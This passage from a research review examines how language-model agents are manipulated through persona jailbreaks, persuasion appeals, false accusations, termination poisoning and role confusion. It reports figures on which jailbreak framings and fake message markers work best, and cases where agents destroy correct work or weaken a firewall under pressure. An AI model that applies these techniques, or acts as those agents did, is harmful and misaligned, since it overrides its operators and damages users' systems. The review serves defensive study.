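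In a separate analysis, the researchers looked for the main way the characters differed and found nearly the same direction in all three models. Consultants and reviewers were near the assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were at the other end. The axis also seems to exist before a model is trained as an assistant. When the researchers pushed base models, which have not had this training, towards the assistant's end, the models described themselves more often as therapists, consultants and other helpful people.

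The researchers changed what a model claimed to be by adding this direction to its activations or subtracting it. When asked to act as a lawyer or a debugger, an unmodified model usually took on the role but still called itself an AI. When the researchers pushed its activations away from the assistant end of the direction, it was more likely to claim a human past or a new name. Qwen, for example, claimed to have a birthplace and years of professional experience.

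Lu and colleagues tested models with 1,100 persona jailbreaks, each combining a harmful question with a character likely to answer it. These produced harmful replies in 65.3% to 88.5% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the model towards the assistant's end reduced the harmful replies substantially. In most cases, the model still engaged with the question and gave a harmless answer instead of refusing.

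Persona text can therefore change behaviour as well as self-description. But the characters in these jailbreaks had values that favoured harmful answers, so a model playing the part well would give one. Another test partly separated the effect of a character's values from the effect of moving away from the assistant persona. The model first answered an unrelated question in character, then received a harmful question. The further its first answer was from the assistant end of the axis, the more often it answered the harmful question. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation. The choice of character also mattered, since demons gave more harmful answers than angels even though both were about equally far from the assistant.

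Personas also drifted without an attack. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns on coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, with other AI models playing the user. The models being tested stayed close to their default persona in coding and writing conversations but moved well away from it in emotional and philosophical ones.

The model's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, though that message depended on the conversation so far. The content of the user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far it had moved since the previous reply. The shifts therefore appear more immediate than the gradual loss of identity that "drift" suggests. This is mildly reassuring for a coding agent, because bounded technical tasks keep moving the model back towards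 its default. But a single message could also move the model a long way. Lu and colleagues put their prompts in system and user messages, so it remains unclear how far a claim in a tool result would move it.

### Flattery, commitment and shared identity

Some attempts at persuasion appeal to how the model supposedly sees itself, whether as clever, consistent, or close to the person asking, without trying to change its name or job. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Pennsylvania, tested seven principles from the psychology of persuasion. Flattery comes under "liking" and shared identity under "unity", while "commitment" means getting agreement to something small before asking for more.

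The only model in the main experiment was GPT-4o mini, from 2024. It received one of two requests it was supposed to refuse: to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug. For each persuasion principle, the researchers wrote one prompt that used it and a similar one that left it out or neutralised it. They ran 1,000 conversations for each combination of request and prompt, 28,000 in total. On average, the model complied 33.3% of the time without the principles and 72.0% of the time with them.

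The group's 2026 follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all with reasoning turned on, using requests about six regulated substances. Over 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% without an appeal to 51.3% with one. The table shows rounded compliance rates without and with each appeal.

| Appeal | Insult, 2025 | Drug, 2025 | Six substances, 2026 |
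| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Commitment | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |
| Liking (flattery) | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Authority | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Reciprocity | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |

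Flattery had no effect on the drug request in 2025 because the control prompt, which contained no flattery, already succeeded 99.9% of the time. The control prompt for the commitment test asked for the same drug but succeeded only 0.7% of the time. Supposedly neutral wording therefore changed GPT-4o mini's compliance rate by almost 100 points, so it is risky to attribute a precise effect to any one appeal. When Meincke and colleagues added three more insults and two more drugs, the average effect of persuasion fell from 39 points to 28. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion increased compliance in only half of the conversations, because compliance in the rest was already near zero or near 100%.

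The 2026 study is a stronger test of whether the effect exists. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant. But the researchers picked substances that the models sometimes refused to explain and sometimes explained, so persuasion could change the response. The 16-point average does not apply to requests that models refuse almost every time. All three models are also the smaller, cheaper ones in their families.

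In Meincke and colleagues' published example, the comparison prompt for commitment is the bare request, and prompts of that kind succeeded 47% of the time. Prompts with flattery, shared identity, authority or reciprocity succeeded less often, at 26% to 45%. If the example is typical, an attacker would have done at least as well with no appeal at all. Those four appeals did better than their own comparison prompts, but the other wording in those prompts had apparently made the models more cautious.

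Commitment is the exception, with large effects in both years. It also gives the model an earlier exchange in which it complied with a similar request. The model may then be trying to be consistent or just continuing a pattern, and the answers that Sandhan and colleagues supplied leave the same uncertainty.

The results for shared identity are weaker evidence about the model's persona than the name suggests. In the 2026 example, both versions of the prompt gave the model the same human character and changed only that character's relationship to the person asking. Meincke and his co-author Dan Shapiro described a more informative comparison in an interview with Eric Dolan for the news site PsyPost. A survey of people in favour of complying made a model more likely to comply, while a survey of AIs had no effect. A model inclined to follow other AIs should have done the reverse. However, they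 gave no figures, and in their 2025 study compliance rose slightly when the social-proof prompt for insults cited other language models.

Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, also quotes the two researchers as saying that newer models comply much less once they detect a persuasion tactic. Obvious flattery may therefore backfire. The user made the request in all of these conversations, so the results concern jailbreaks. They do not show what a compliment in a web page would do, or whether a negative description of an agent would pressure it.

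### Persona change or ordinary instruction following

A sceptic can explain most of these results without appealing to identity. A system message that assigns a persona and a later message that assigns another are both instructions, and models often follow the later of two instructions, as Laddha and colleagues found with plain formatting rules. Supplied questionnaire answers are examples for the model to copy, and a persona jailbreak is a request to play a role that includes giving harmful answers. On this view, "Ada" is just another setting in the prompt, and an identity claim is no more able to override the surrounding rules than any other instruction.

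The best evidence against the sceptic comes from a method that Lu and colleagues call activation capping. While the model is running, software checks how far its activations lie towards the assistant's end of the axis and corrects them if they fall below a minimum:

*h* ← *h* − *v* × min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the activation at one layer, *v* is the axis, scaled to length one, and ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is the position of *h* along it. The minimum, τ, was close to the average position of the model's default replies. If the position is below τ, the formula adds just enough of *v* to bring it up to τ. Otherwise the last term is zero and nothing changes. Applying the formula at several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering the models' combined performance on four benchmarks, one of which measures how well a model follows ordinary instructions.

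If persona prompts worked only through general instruction following, an intervention that blocks them should have damaged that too. But the benchmark contains no requests to play a role, so capping may simply make the model worse at role-play. In that case, there would still be no evidence that a changed persona makes a model drop an operator's rule.

To test that directly, an experimenter could give the shop's agent its refund rule and put an unjustified refund request in a customer's ticket. One version of the ticket would add a sentence saying that the agent is really a different assistant, and another would make the same claim about an assistant at some other shop. Neither sentence tells the agent what to do, so an agent that was only following instructions should give the same number of refunds in both. More refunds in the first version would suggest that the claim had changed which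 rules the agent took to be its own. The experiment would also need a version with the identity claim and no refund request, in case the claim alone makes the agent careless.

A second comparison would replace the persona with a plain instruction to behave in the same way. If a request for blunt, uncooperative answers has the same effect as a blunt, uncooperative character, the character adds nothing. The experiment should also measure a behaviour that the injected text never mentions or demonstrates. A model that has just read introverted questionnaire answers will probably give more of them, but it would be much more surprising if it also started saving files in a folder the operator had told it not to use.

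Activation measurements could help interpret the result if the experimenter compares the Assistant Axis with random directions of the same strength, as the follow-up to Geng and colleagues' work did with its own pattern. The experimenter also has to test the identity claim in both a user message and a tool result, because a user may legitimately give a model a new name or character, but a tool result such as a customer's ticket has no authority to do so.

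## Experiments on false corrections and accusations

An agent can safely ignore every web page that tells it who it is. If it also ignored every message saying that something is wrong, false corrections couldn't mislead it, but it would not be much use because it would miss genuine ones.

A false correction or accusation can cast doubt on an answer the model gave, work an agent finished, or an instruction it received. A model can recheck an answer by working it out again, and an agent can often recheck its work by running a test. Neither method works for an instruction, because only the person who gave it knows whether it still stands. Researchers have studied doubt about answers the longest. Two large experiments from 2026 cover doubt about an agent's work, but there is very little evidence on doubt about instructions.

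### How far to believe a retraction

Suppose a shop's support agent has a rule about refunds, and a message arrives saying that the rule is outdated. Let *O* mean that the rule really is outdated and *R* that a retraction arrives. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the rule is outdated, given the retraction:

P(*O* | *R*) = P(*R* | *O*) P(*O*) / [P(*R* | *O*) P(*O*) + P(*R* | not *O*) P(not *O*)]

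In this example with made-up numbers, the rule has a 5% chance of being outdated, and if it is, a retraction arrives 90% of the time. If the rule is still current, a false retraction appears 1% of the time on an authenticated channel that only the operator can use, and 50% of the time on an open channel such as customer tickets. The probability that the rule is outdated, given a retraction, is 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.0095), or about 83%, on the authenticated channel and 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.475), or about 9%, on the open channel.

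A retraction can have identical wording on both channels. On the authenticated channel, a retraction is 90 times as likely when the rule is outdated as when it isn't, but on the open channel it is only 1.8 times as likely. If attackers sent a false retraction every time, the probability that the rule is outdated would be 4.5%, slightly lower than before the message arrived. A more convincing message doesn't help the agent much, since an attacker can copy the wording. A false claim about the speaker helps the attacker far more, because an agent that mistakes the open channel for the authenticated one will be 83% sure that the rule is outdated when it should be 9% sure.

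The agent's best choice also depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If there is a 9% chance that the rule is outdated, the agent should drop it only if following an outdated rule would do more than about ten times as much harm as dropping a valid one. Asking the operator usually does less harm than either mistake, and it respects the instruction hierarchy.

### Doubt about answers

A model is sycophantic when it gives way to what someone says or wants against the evidence it has. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research on sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues (2024) found that models shift their judgements towards what the user believes. Pandey (2026) reported that a model can register a user's claim as false and agree with it anyway. Kuan-Yen Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the role of a message affects whether a model openly rejects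 the same error.

Mao and colleagues point out that these studies score what a model writes and stop before any tool call that might follow. For an agent, the tool calls matter most, because an agent that disputes the blame but still deletes the file does much more harm than one that apologises for a mistake it didn't make and changes nothing.

### Accusations against correct work

Mao and colleagues built CAVE-BENCH to measure what agents do after a false accusation. It has 365 tasks in six areas: coding, web services, social media, files, software operations and financial transactions. In 172 of them, the agent inherits correct work along with records that justify it. In the other 193, the agent first does the work itself, and a run counts only if the result is correct. The agent then receives a false claim, in a message, file or other context, that the work caused a problem.

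In one task, a website uses the correct security certificate, and the project's history contains the ticket that approved it. An infrastructure lead blames the certificate for a mismatch and asks the agent to fix it. The agent can't reach the certificate provider's dashboard, which would show whether the lead is right. No replacement certificate exists, so removing the current one would take the site's secure connections offline. The agent should leave the certificate in place and ask for the provider's data.

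In every task, the workspace contains reasons to keep the work, but the agent can't access the facts that would refute the accusation. The accusation is supposed to leave the choice of remedy to the agent, although some of the forged documents suggest one.

After each run, a program replays a fixed set of ordinary events on the system as the agent left it. Harm is the share of these events that fail. In the certificate task, the events are 60 secure connections, which all succeed with the certificate in place and all fail without it. Other tasks allow partial harm. In one, 17 events split sums of money to the exact cent, and an agent that breaks only the weighted splits causes five of them to fail, for a harm of 29%. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, read the transcripts and judged whether the agent had accepted the blame and whether it had based its decision on the evidence. On 60 audited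 runs, it agreed with experts 85% of the time on blame and 88% on use of evidence.

The table shows rounded results for nine of the 14 models, all running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness. "After using the evidence" means the agent cited the evidence for its stated decision before it changed anything.

| Model | Accepted blame, at least in part | Damaged the work | Damaged it after using the evidence |
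| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4% | 13% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9% | 20% | 12% |
| GLM-5.2 | 8% | 22% | 11% |
| Kimi K3 | 17% | 23% | 7% |
| Grok 4.5 | 29% | 27% | 3% |
| Hy3 | 17% | 31% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 48% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 69% | 60% | 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 52% | 60% | 7% |

MiniMax-M2.7 did worst, damaging correct work in 60.06% of runs. Across all 14 models, the rate was about 37%. The models were recent when Mao and colleagues tested them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model from July 2026, damaged correct work in almost half its runs.

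Mao and colleagues stress that how often a model accepts blame can differ from how often it does damage. Kimi K3 and Hy3, for example, accepted blame equally often, but Hy3 did damage more often. The two rates still have a correlation of about 0.96 across the 14 models. A test based only on a model's replies would therefore rank the models fairly well, although it would underestimate the damage from the most resistant ones. Claude Sonnet 5 damaged the work more than three times as often as it accepted the blame.

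### Damage despite the evidence

In the certificate task, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that no replacement existed and that the site needed the certificate, then deleted it. Three other models with the same evidence kept the certificate and asked the provider to check.

Some failures were more gradual. Hy3 had removed hidden operating-system files from a design project, then received a message blaming the removal for breaking an external preview. It found the project's policy, which required the tool's owner to confirm that such files were needed, but restored one file without that confirmation. It called this a reversible stopgap, and the replay assigned 30% harm. In another task, Claude Opus 5 at first refused to lower a connection limit because nobody had produced the policy that supposedly required it. When a colleague repeated the claim and named a section of the policy, Opus 5 cut the limit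 from 64 to 8, even though recorded demand was near 60.

Mao and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to confess and then do damage, while stronger ones more often override evidence they have already found. Both Claude models had found the evidence before doing damage in 59% of their damaging runs, compared with 2% for Qwen3.5-9B. But "stronger" here mostly means better at CAVE-BENCH, and Qwen3.5-9B had few chances to override the evidence because it rarely used it. Among runs that made full use of the evidence, Claude Sonnet 5 did damage in 8% and MiniMax-M2.7 in 19%.

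Overall, agents also damaged the work much less often in runs where they fully used the evidence. The published shares imply damage in about 11% of those runs and at least 78% of the rest. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because an agent that changes the work before reading the records doesn't get full credit for using the evidence. Still, the striking cases don't show that evidence makes no difference.

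### Where the accusation comes from

CAVE-BENCH also varies how the doubt reaches the agent and what kind of pressure comes with it. The percentages below are the share of runs across all 14 models that ended in damage.

| How the doubt arrives | Damage | Kind of pressure | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing project instructions or notes | 54% | Authority | 46% |
| Direct claim by a user or colleague | 46% | Supposed evidence | 42% |
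| Forged document or alert | 43% | Description of the agent as error-prone | 38% |
| Misleading symptom, such as an old error log | 22% | Urgency or emotion | 37% |
| The agent's own earlier notes | 12% | None | 17% |

Project instruction files did the most damage. Coding agents normally treat these files as guidance for the whole project, so text there starts with more credibility than a passing remark. In these tasks, the files also contained an unsafe rule in addition to a negative account of the agent's reliability.

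One file described the agent as tending to make permissions too strict, which is an identity claim, and said it should restore service quickly. A later message blamed the agent for permissions that were too strict. Agents did damage in 38% of the runs with this kind of pressure, compared with 17% without pressure. This suggests that a negative description of an agent may change what it does, but each task has only one kind of pressure, so the two figures come from different tasks. The conditions also overlap, because many of the tasks without pressure are probably ones where the doubt comes from the agent's own notes and nobody accuses it. The comparison between authority and urgency has the same problem.

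Persistence also seems to increase damage, which rose from 31% after a mild challenge to 42% after direct blame and 47% when a second, stronger accusation followed the agent's first reply. People have also manipulated live agents in conversation (see the section on deployed systems).

Sometimes the pressure came from the harness, through a goal loop that kept sending the agent back to work until it met a stated condition. Of the runs with a goal loop, 44% ended in damage. In one of these, a shop manager blamed failed checkouts on a firewall rule that blocked a known attack on the orders database. Hy3 at first kept the rule because it couldn't access the log that could confirm the problem. After the loop returned the task as unfinished several times, with no new evidence, Hy3 changed the rule to log the attack instead of blocking it. In the replay, all ten attack attempts reached the database.

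On average, agents did not defend their own work more firmly than work they had inherited. The damage rate was 39% for work they had just done and checked, and 35% for inherited work. The difference varied by model. Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose from 6% on inherited work to 18% on its own, while Qwen3.5-9B's fell from 70% to 51%. However, the two groups contain different tasks, and some models often failed to do the work correctly. GLM-5.2 succeeded in only 108 of 193 tasks, so its rate for fresh work covers only the tasks it could do.

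### Differences between harnesses

Three of the models also ran in other harnesses. Grok 4.5 damaged the work in 27% of runs in Claude Code, 37% in Codex, 40% in Hermes and 43% in OpenCode. MiniMax-M3 did damage most often in Claude Code, in 42% of runs, compared with 30% to 35% in the other harnesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was between 48% and 50% in all four.

A result from one harness therefore can't be assumed to hold in another, even for the same model. The harnesses differ in their built-in prompts, their tools and the way they delegate work. Mao and colleagues did not vary these one at a time, so the cause of the differences in results is unknown. All the other comparisons between models come from Claude Code, and an Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5, wrote the tasks, which two people then reviewed. Either the harness or the authorship of the tasks might have favoured the two Claude models,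 which were not run in any other harness.

### Three interventions

Mao and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the damage, using GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in all four harnesses.

- A written evidence rule told the agent not to delete or reverse verified work without new evidence that it could check in the workspace.
- A gate in the harness blocked irreversible actions until the agent cited such evidence or a user confirmed the action a second time.
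- A gate with a live signal did the same, but only after the recent transcript showed signs of a false confession or of ignored evidence.

| Intervention | Accepted blame | Damaged the work | Average harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 39% | 42% | 34% |
| Written evidence rule | 17% | 13% | 11% |
| Gate on irreversible actions | 23% | 12% | 10% |
| Gate with a live signal | 19% | 11% | 9% |

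The gate with a live signal cut average harm by 74%. The written rule cut it by 67%, though it is only a few sentences long and needs no new software. But a gate can stop the damage even after the agent has accepted the blame.

All three interventions suit this benchmark unusually well, because every accusation in CAVE-BENCH is false and the workspace never contains evidence that supports it. A rule that demands such evidence is therefore always right. But a real fault can show up only in a remote system, and then the same rule would stop the agent from fixing it until somebody supplied proof or confirmed the change.

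In terms of the Bayes example, the chance that the work is at fault is zero in every task. An agent that never changed finished work would get a perfect score for avoiding harm, but nobody would want to use it. Mao and colleagues say that the design could also include justified accusations. Until somebody runs that version, the results measure how often agents give in when they shouldn't, but not how well they tell false accusations from true ones.

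### False signals that a task is unfinished

A doubt claim can also keep an agent working after it should have stopped. Most agents decide for themselves when a task is complete, based on a context that includes text by strangers. *LoopTrap* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) named the attack on this decision "termination poisoning". The attacker aims to make the agent take more steps, which costs its owner more money, rather than to change its answer or obtain private data.

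Xu and colleagues injected text that made a finished task look incomplete, whereas the forged exchange that Chen and Yao used made an unfinished task look finished. Xu and colleagues tried ten versions in four groups: false reports of progress, appeals to things like authority or effort already spent, demands for endless checks, and praise or scores that reward carrying on.

The experiments covered eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 60 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps and tools to answer. The main measure was the number of steps a model took under attack divided by the number it took without the attack. With attack texts prepared in advance, this ratio averaged 2.33, so a task that normally takes ten steps would take about 23. Model averages ranged from 1.31 for GLM-5 to 3.50 for GPT-4o mini. This ranking is somewhat uncertain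 because the text of the paper names other models as the most and least vulnerable.

Tasks with a checkable answer were generally harder to prolong. A false claim of authority multiplied the number of steps by 3.58 on technology questions but by only 1.68 on mathematics. A possible explanation is that a model can stop once it has verified its answer, whereas on a research question it can always look for another source.

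Xu and colleagues then automated the attack. Their program probed each model's weaknesses, wrote texts to suit the model and the task, and revised them after each failure. The average rose to 3.57 times the normal number of steps, with a maximum of 25. Given 20 rounds of up to three attempts each, the program at least doubled the number of steps in 86.3% of model-task combinations. The success rate for a single attempt is lower.

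The experiment can't show how much of the effect came from the false claim itself. Some of the injected texts also included an instruction to keep going, and the comparison runs contained no added text. An agent could follow an injected instruction to do more checking without believing that its work is incomplete. The tools were also simulated and returned realistic output written to fit each task, so another search probably always produced something to read. Real websites can fail or return repeated content, which could shorten some loops and lengthen others.

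Xu and colleagues did not test any defences. They suggest that a separate module, isolated from the retrieved text, should check progress against objective criteria before the agent continues. Such a check would be easier for mathematics than for the open-ended questions where agents were most vulnerable.

### False beliefs about the user's request

Evidence on doubt about an instruction is the hardest to find. The nearest study is *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, by an independent researcher, Ou (2026). "Injected" here means that Ou planted the false beliefs by editing the model's activations, not by adding text to the prompt. This requires direct access to the running model, which someone who edits a web page doesn't have.

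The experiments used six open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all of which reason in writing before they answer. Ou recorded a model's activations as it prepared to write a haiku about one topic, such as a quark, and removed the part shared with other prompts. Ou then added the remainder to the model's activations at the end of a different prompt, such as a request for a haiku about a cellphone, and let the model run without further changes.

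When asked to repeat the request word for word, the models named the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. For the four models whose haikus Ou could score, 95 of 96 poems were about the planted topic. Warnings in the prompt barely helped. Even when the warning named the real topic, only 3% of the poems were about that topic alone.

Some of the models' reasoning included an invented explanation for the conflict, such as that the user had made a mistake or changed their mind. Ou examined 72 replies from one 7-billion-parameter model that had been warned, and found such explanations in 29% of them. They were more common when the warning was more explicit. The figure is approximate because a human and a model coding the same replies agreed only moderately on what counted as an invented explanation.

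Ou interprets the edit as changing what the model believes about its request, rather than just pushing its output towards a topic. A comparison with ordinary activation steering supports this interpretation. Steering adds a direction for the topic while the model writes, and it either left the real topic in place or produced repetitive nonsense. In another test, Ou left the request and the warning untouched and edited only the activations for a neutral instruction that followed them. The model still misreported its request in seven of eight cases. Its account of the request clearly differed from the text it was given, though whether this amounts to a belief is debatable.

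The result most relevant to prompt injection comes from a small control experiment that did not edit the model's activations. Ou asked the same 7-billion-parameter model for a haiku in ordinary text, then added an explicit warning that the user had asked for a different topic. The model switched to the topic in the warning in six of eight cases. It did not switch when Ou only asked it to reread the request or mentioned that something was off.

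So the resistance to correction in Ou's main experiments came from the edit. Without it, the model usually accepted a plain correction, as a user would want. But the correction was in the same prompt as the request, so the user could well have written it. Eight cases on one small model can't show whether an agent that accepts a correction there would also accept one from a web page.

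## Measurements of who the model thinks is speaking

An agent's replies rarely show whether it has mistaken the source of an instruction it follows, so researchers have looked at the model's activations. If a model distinguishes between speakers, some pattern in its activations should differ between text it treats as the user's and text it treats as a tool's.

### Role probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to read out what they encode. A role probe takes *h*, a token's activation at one layer. For each role *r*, it has a list of weights, *w*ᵣ, and a constant, *b*ᵣ, from which it computes the probability of that role:

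P(*r* | *h*) = exp(*w*ᵣ · *h* + *b*ᵣ) / Σₛ exp(*w*ₛ · *h* + *b*ₛ)

The sum in the denominator runs over all the roles. If the totals *w* · *h* + *b* for one token are 2 for user, 0 for tool and −1 for assistant, the exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 0.37, and the probability for user is 7.39 / 8.76, or about 84%. Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the probe's weights until the probe usually gives the right label a high probability.

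What the probe learns depends on its training examples. In ordinary chat logs, text labelled as user is mostly questions and requests, while text labelled as tool is mostly data. A probe trained on such logs could do well just by recognising questions. It would then give a question in a web page a high user probability regardless of how the model treats the page.

Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, avoided this problem by training their probes on identical text under different labels. For each model, they took 250 passages that were not conversations, mostly web text, and put a copy of each under each of five labels: system, user, assistant, tool and the model's private reasoning. Because the copies differ only in their labels, the probe can tell them apart only by the label's effect on the activations of the text under it. The researchers left out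 the label tokens and added filler text where a label's format would have shifted the passage to a different position. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which it had never seen in training.

"Userness" is the probe's estimate of the probability that the model represents a token as user text. A score of 85% does not mean that the model is 85% sure who wrote the token. The probabilities for all the roles must add up to 100%, even for a token that resembles none of them.

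### User-style text under a tool label

Ye and colleagues took 200 conversations between people and chatbots and had each tested model rewrite the chatbot's side in its own words. They measured the scores twice, once with the correct labels and once with the whole conversation labelled as tool output. The second labelling resembles an injection, in which text that reads like a user's request arrives through a tool. If labels determined the role, the user score should have fallen to nearly zero under the second labelling.

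| Model | User's text, user label: user score | User's text, tool label: user score | User's text, tool label: tool score | Model's replies, tool label: assistant score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 90.4% |

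The wrong label lowered the user score by only 3 to 12 points, leaving it at 76% to 88%. The pattern was similar across the layers of all four models. Removing the labels also made little difference. The probes still recovered the original roles, even though they had learned only from labels. Style and labels therefore seem to move the activations in the same direction, and style moves them further. These results are the evidence for role confusion in models. Ye and colleagues also found that text imitating a model's own reasoning can register as its reasoning, and that such imitations often succeeded where ordinary attacks failed.

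They conclude from these results that the boundary between roles does not exist inside the model, which goes further than the evidence. The probe learned to tell identical passages apart by their labels, so the labels must leave some trace in the activations. The model may also encode the label in a direction that this probe doesn't read. A second probe, trained on user-style text under both labels, could test this. If it recovered the true label, the model would be failing to use the information it needs rather than lacking it.

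Relabelling a whole conversation is also a stronger manipulation than hiding one request in a web page. In 100 pages with an injected command, the command's average user score was 51% and its average tool score was about 33%. The model's activations still leaned towards the wrong speaker, but much less than in the table.

### Role scores and attack success

To find out whether the score predicts behaviour, Ye and colleagues gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a command line and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained a command to send a file of simulated passwords to an outside server. The wording of the command never changed. What changed was the text around it, for which they wrote 212 versions:

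- 73 stated in plain words where the command came from;
- 42 imitated the message markers of other companies' models;
- 67 varied the format of such markers;
- 30 added text that indicated no role.

The researchers measured the user score on the command alone, so any difference between versions had to come from how the surrounding text changed the model's representation of the same words. Versions that attributed the command to the user made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by user score. A claim about who is speaking can therefore change the model's internal representation of a command as well as the model's reply. However, the five highest-scoring versions all imitated chat formatting, so the ranking is better evidence that false markers have this effect than that plain statements do.

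In 1,000 attempts, the agent sent the file 2% of the time when the score was in the lowest group and 70% of the time when it was in the highest, and the rate rose nearly steadily in between. The probe measures the score before the model starts its response.

Versions that name the user might be better attacks for some reason unrelated to the user score, so Ye and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that included both the score and the role each version declared. With the declared role held fixed, the coefficient on the user score was 6.01. Each extra 10 points therefore multiplied the odds of success by about 1.8, enough to raise a 20% chance of success to about 31%. At the same user score, declaring the user role rather than the assistant role multiplied the odds by about 2.3. Either the probe measures role confusion imperfectly, or a claim about the speaker also affects success in some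 way that the score doesn't capture.

All 1,000 attempts used gpt-oss-20b, an unusually vulnerable model. In a separate test by the same researchers, ordinary injections in web pages succeeded 26% of the time on gpt-oss-20b and at most 2% of the time on the other OpenAI models tested.

*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) adapted role probes to two more open-weight models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B. It measured how much injected text resembled system text rather than user text, and reported the results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless input (0.5 is chance). The AUROC for successful attacks was 0.82 on Qwen and 0.80 on Gemma, compared with 0.63 and 0.76 for failed attacks.

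The link between role scores and success therefore appears on other models too, though the difference on Gemma is small. Part of that difference may come from how Gupta and Tembey built the attack set. They rewrote some failed attacks to present the injected instruction as authoritative, and kept only the rewrites that worked. These rewrites make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, so the successful group contains more authoritative wording by design. On Qwen they make up only 53 of 800, too few to explain the larger difference there.

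### Long system prompts

Earlier studies found that system prompts lose priority as they get longer. One proposed explanation is that the model's attention to them weakens with distance. Another, from Ye and colleagues, is that the later parts of a long system prompt no longer register as system text.

They removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted a correctly labelled system prompt about 100 tokens in. On gpt-oss-20b, the real system prompt had an average system score of 5%, while unlabelled text at the beginning scored close to 100%. Even when the system prompt came first, the system score fell quickly with position. Position therefore seems to matter for the system role as style does for the other roles. An operator's rule in the fifth paragraph of a system prompt has the right label, but the model may not represent it as coming from the operator.

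This experiment measured scores and did not test whether the model followed late rules less often. In a second experiment, the researchers used 160 conflicts between system and user instructions, based on prompts from Geng and colleagues, and tried to predict when the model would follow the user's instruction. The ratio of system score to user score gave an AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.74, compared with 0.59 for input length. The ratio helps predict which instruction the model will follow, but it would still misjudge many individual conflicts.

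Models also don't always obey text that looks like system text. Laddha and colleagues found that Qwen models often followed the later of two separate messages, even when the earlier one was the operator's. The position test used only gpt-oss-20b, and Ye and colleagues note that training on system prompts differs greatly between models. If the test's result holds for other models, an injection in a tool result would usually arrive too late for its position to make it look like system text. Its style could still make it look like user text, and the operator's later rules would look less like system text to the model.

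### Perceiving a role and memorising an attack

Suppose a web page contains a request for an agent to send someone a file of passwords. Ye and colleagues describe two ways the agent could resist. With role perception, the model represents the page as tool output, so the request has no authority regardless of its content. With attack memorisation, the model recognises a request for a password file as a common attack from its training.

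Both agents refuse, so they would score the same on a benchmark of known attacks. They differ when an attacker invents a new request, which only the first agent can be expected to ignore. They also differ when the user really wants a sensitive file uploaded to a backup server. The first agent uploads it, while the second may refuse because the request looks like an attack, so its decision depends less on who is asking than on what the model considers dangerous.

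Ye and colleagues conclude that current models resist injections mostly through memorisation. Their evidence is the probe results and the success of human attackers, who revise their attempts until they defeat models with nearly perfect benchmark scores. Memorisation would also explain why ordinary injections failed on most of the OpenAI models the researchers tested.

A model may refuse an injected instruction to upload passwords because uploading them has nothing to do with summarising a page, or because the harm would be serious. Neither reason requires the model to know the instruction's true source or to have seen a similar attack, so a failure to perceive roles does not prove that the model resists injections by memorising them.

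A better test gives the model the same request in two roles. In Fisher's small trial of this kind, Claude Opus 5 obeyed the request when it came from the user but not when it came in a tool result, except in some attempts with false message markers. The source seems to have mattered, but the model is closed and its role scores are unknown.

Some failures may occur even when the model perceives the risk correctly. Gupta and Tembey cite a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues, which examined 634 steps in which an agent running on Qwen3-8B had received an injection and a probe had detected a trace of it. In 47% of these steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but did nothing to defend against it.

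### Predicting which instruction will win

A model can represent both speakers correctly and still favour the wrong one. *How Language Models Choose Sides* looks for signs of that choice in the model's activations. Its benchmark has 41 pairs of instructions that can't both be followed, such as answering in JSON (a data format) and answering in plain prose. The researchers put one instruction in the system message and the other in the user message, then swapped them. A program checked which one the reply followed. With 50 tasks, five wordings of each instruction and control conditions, this came to 114,800 prompts per model.

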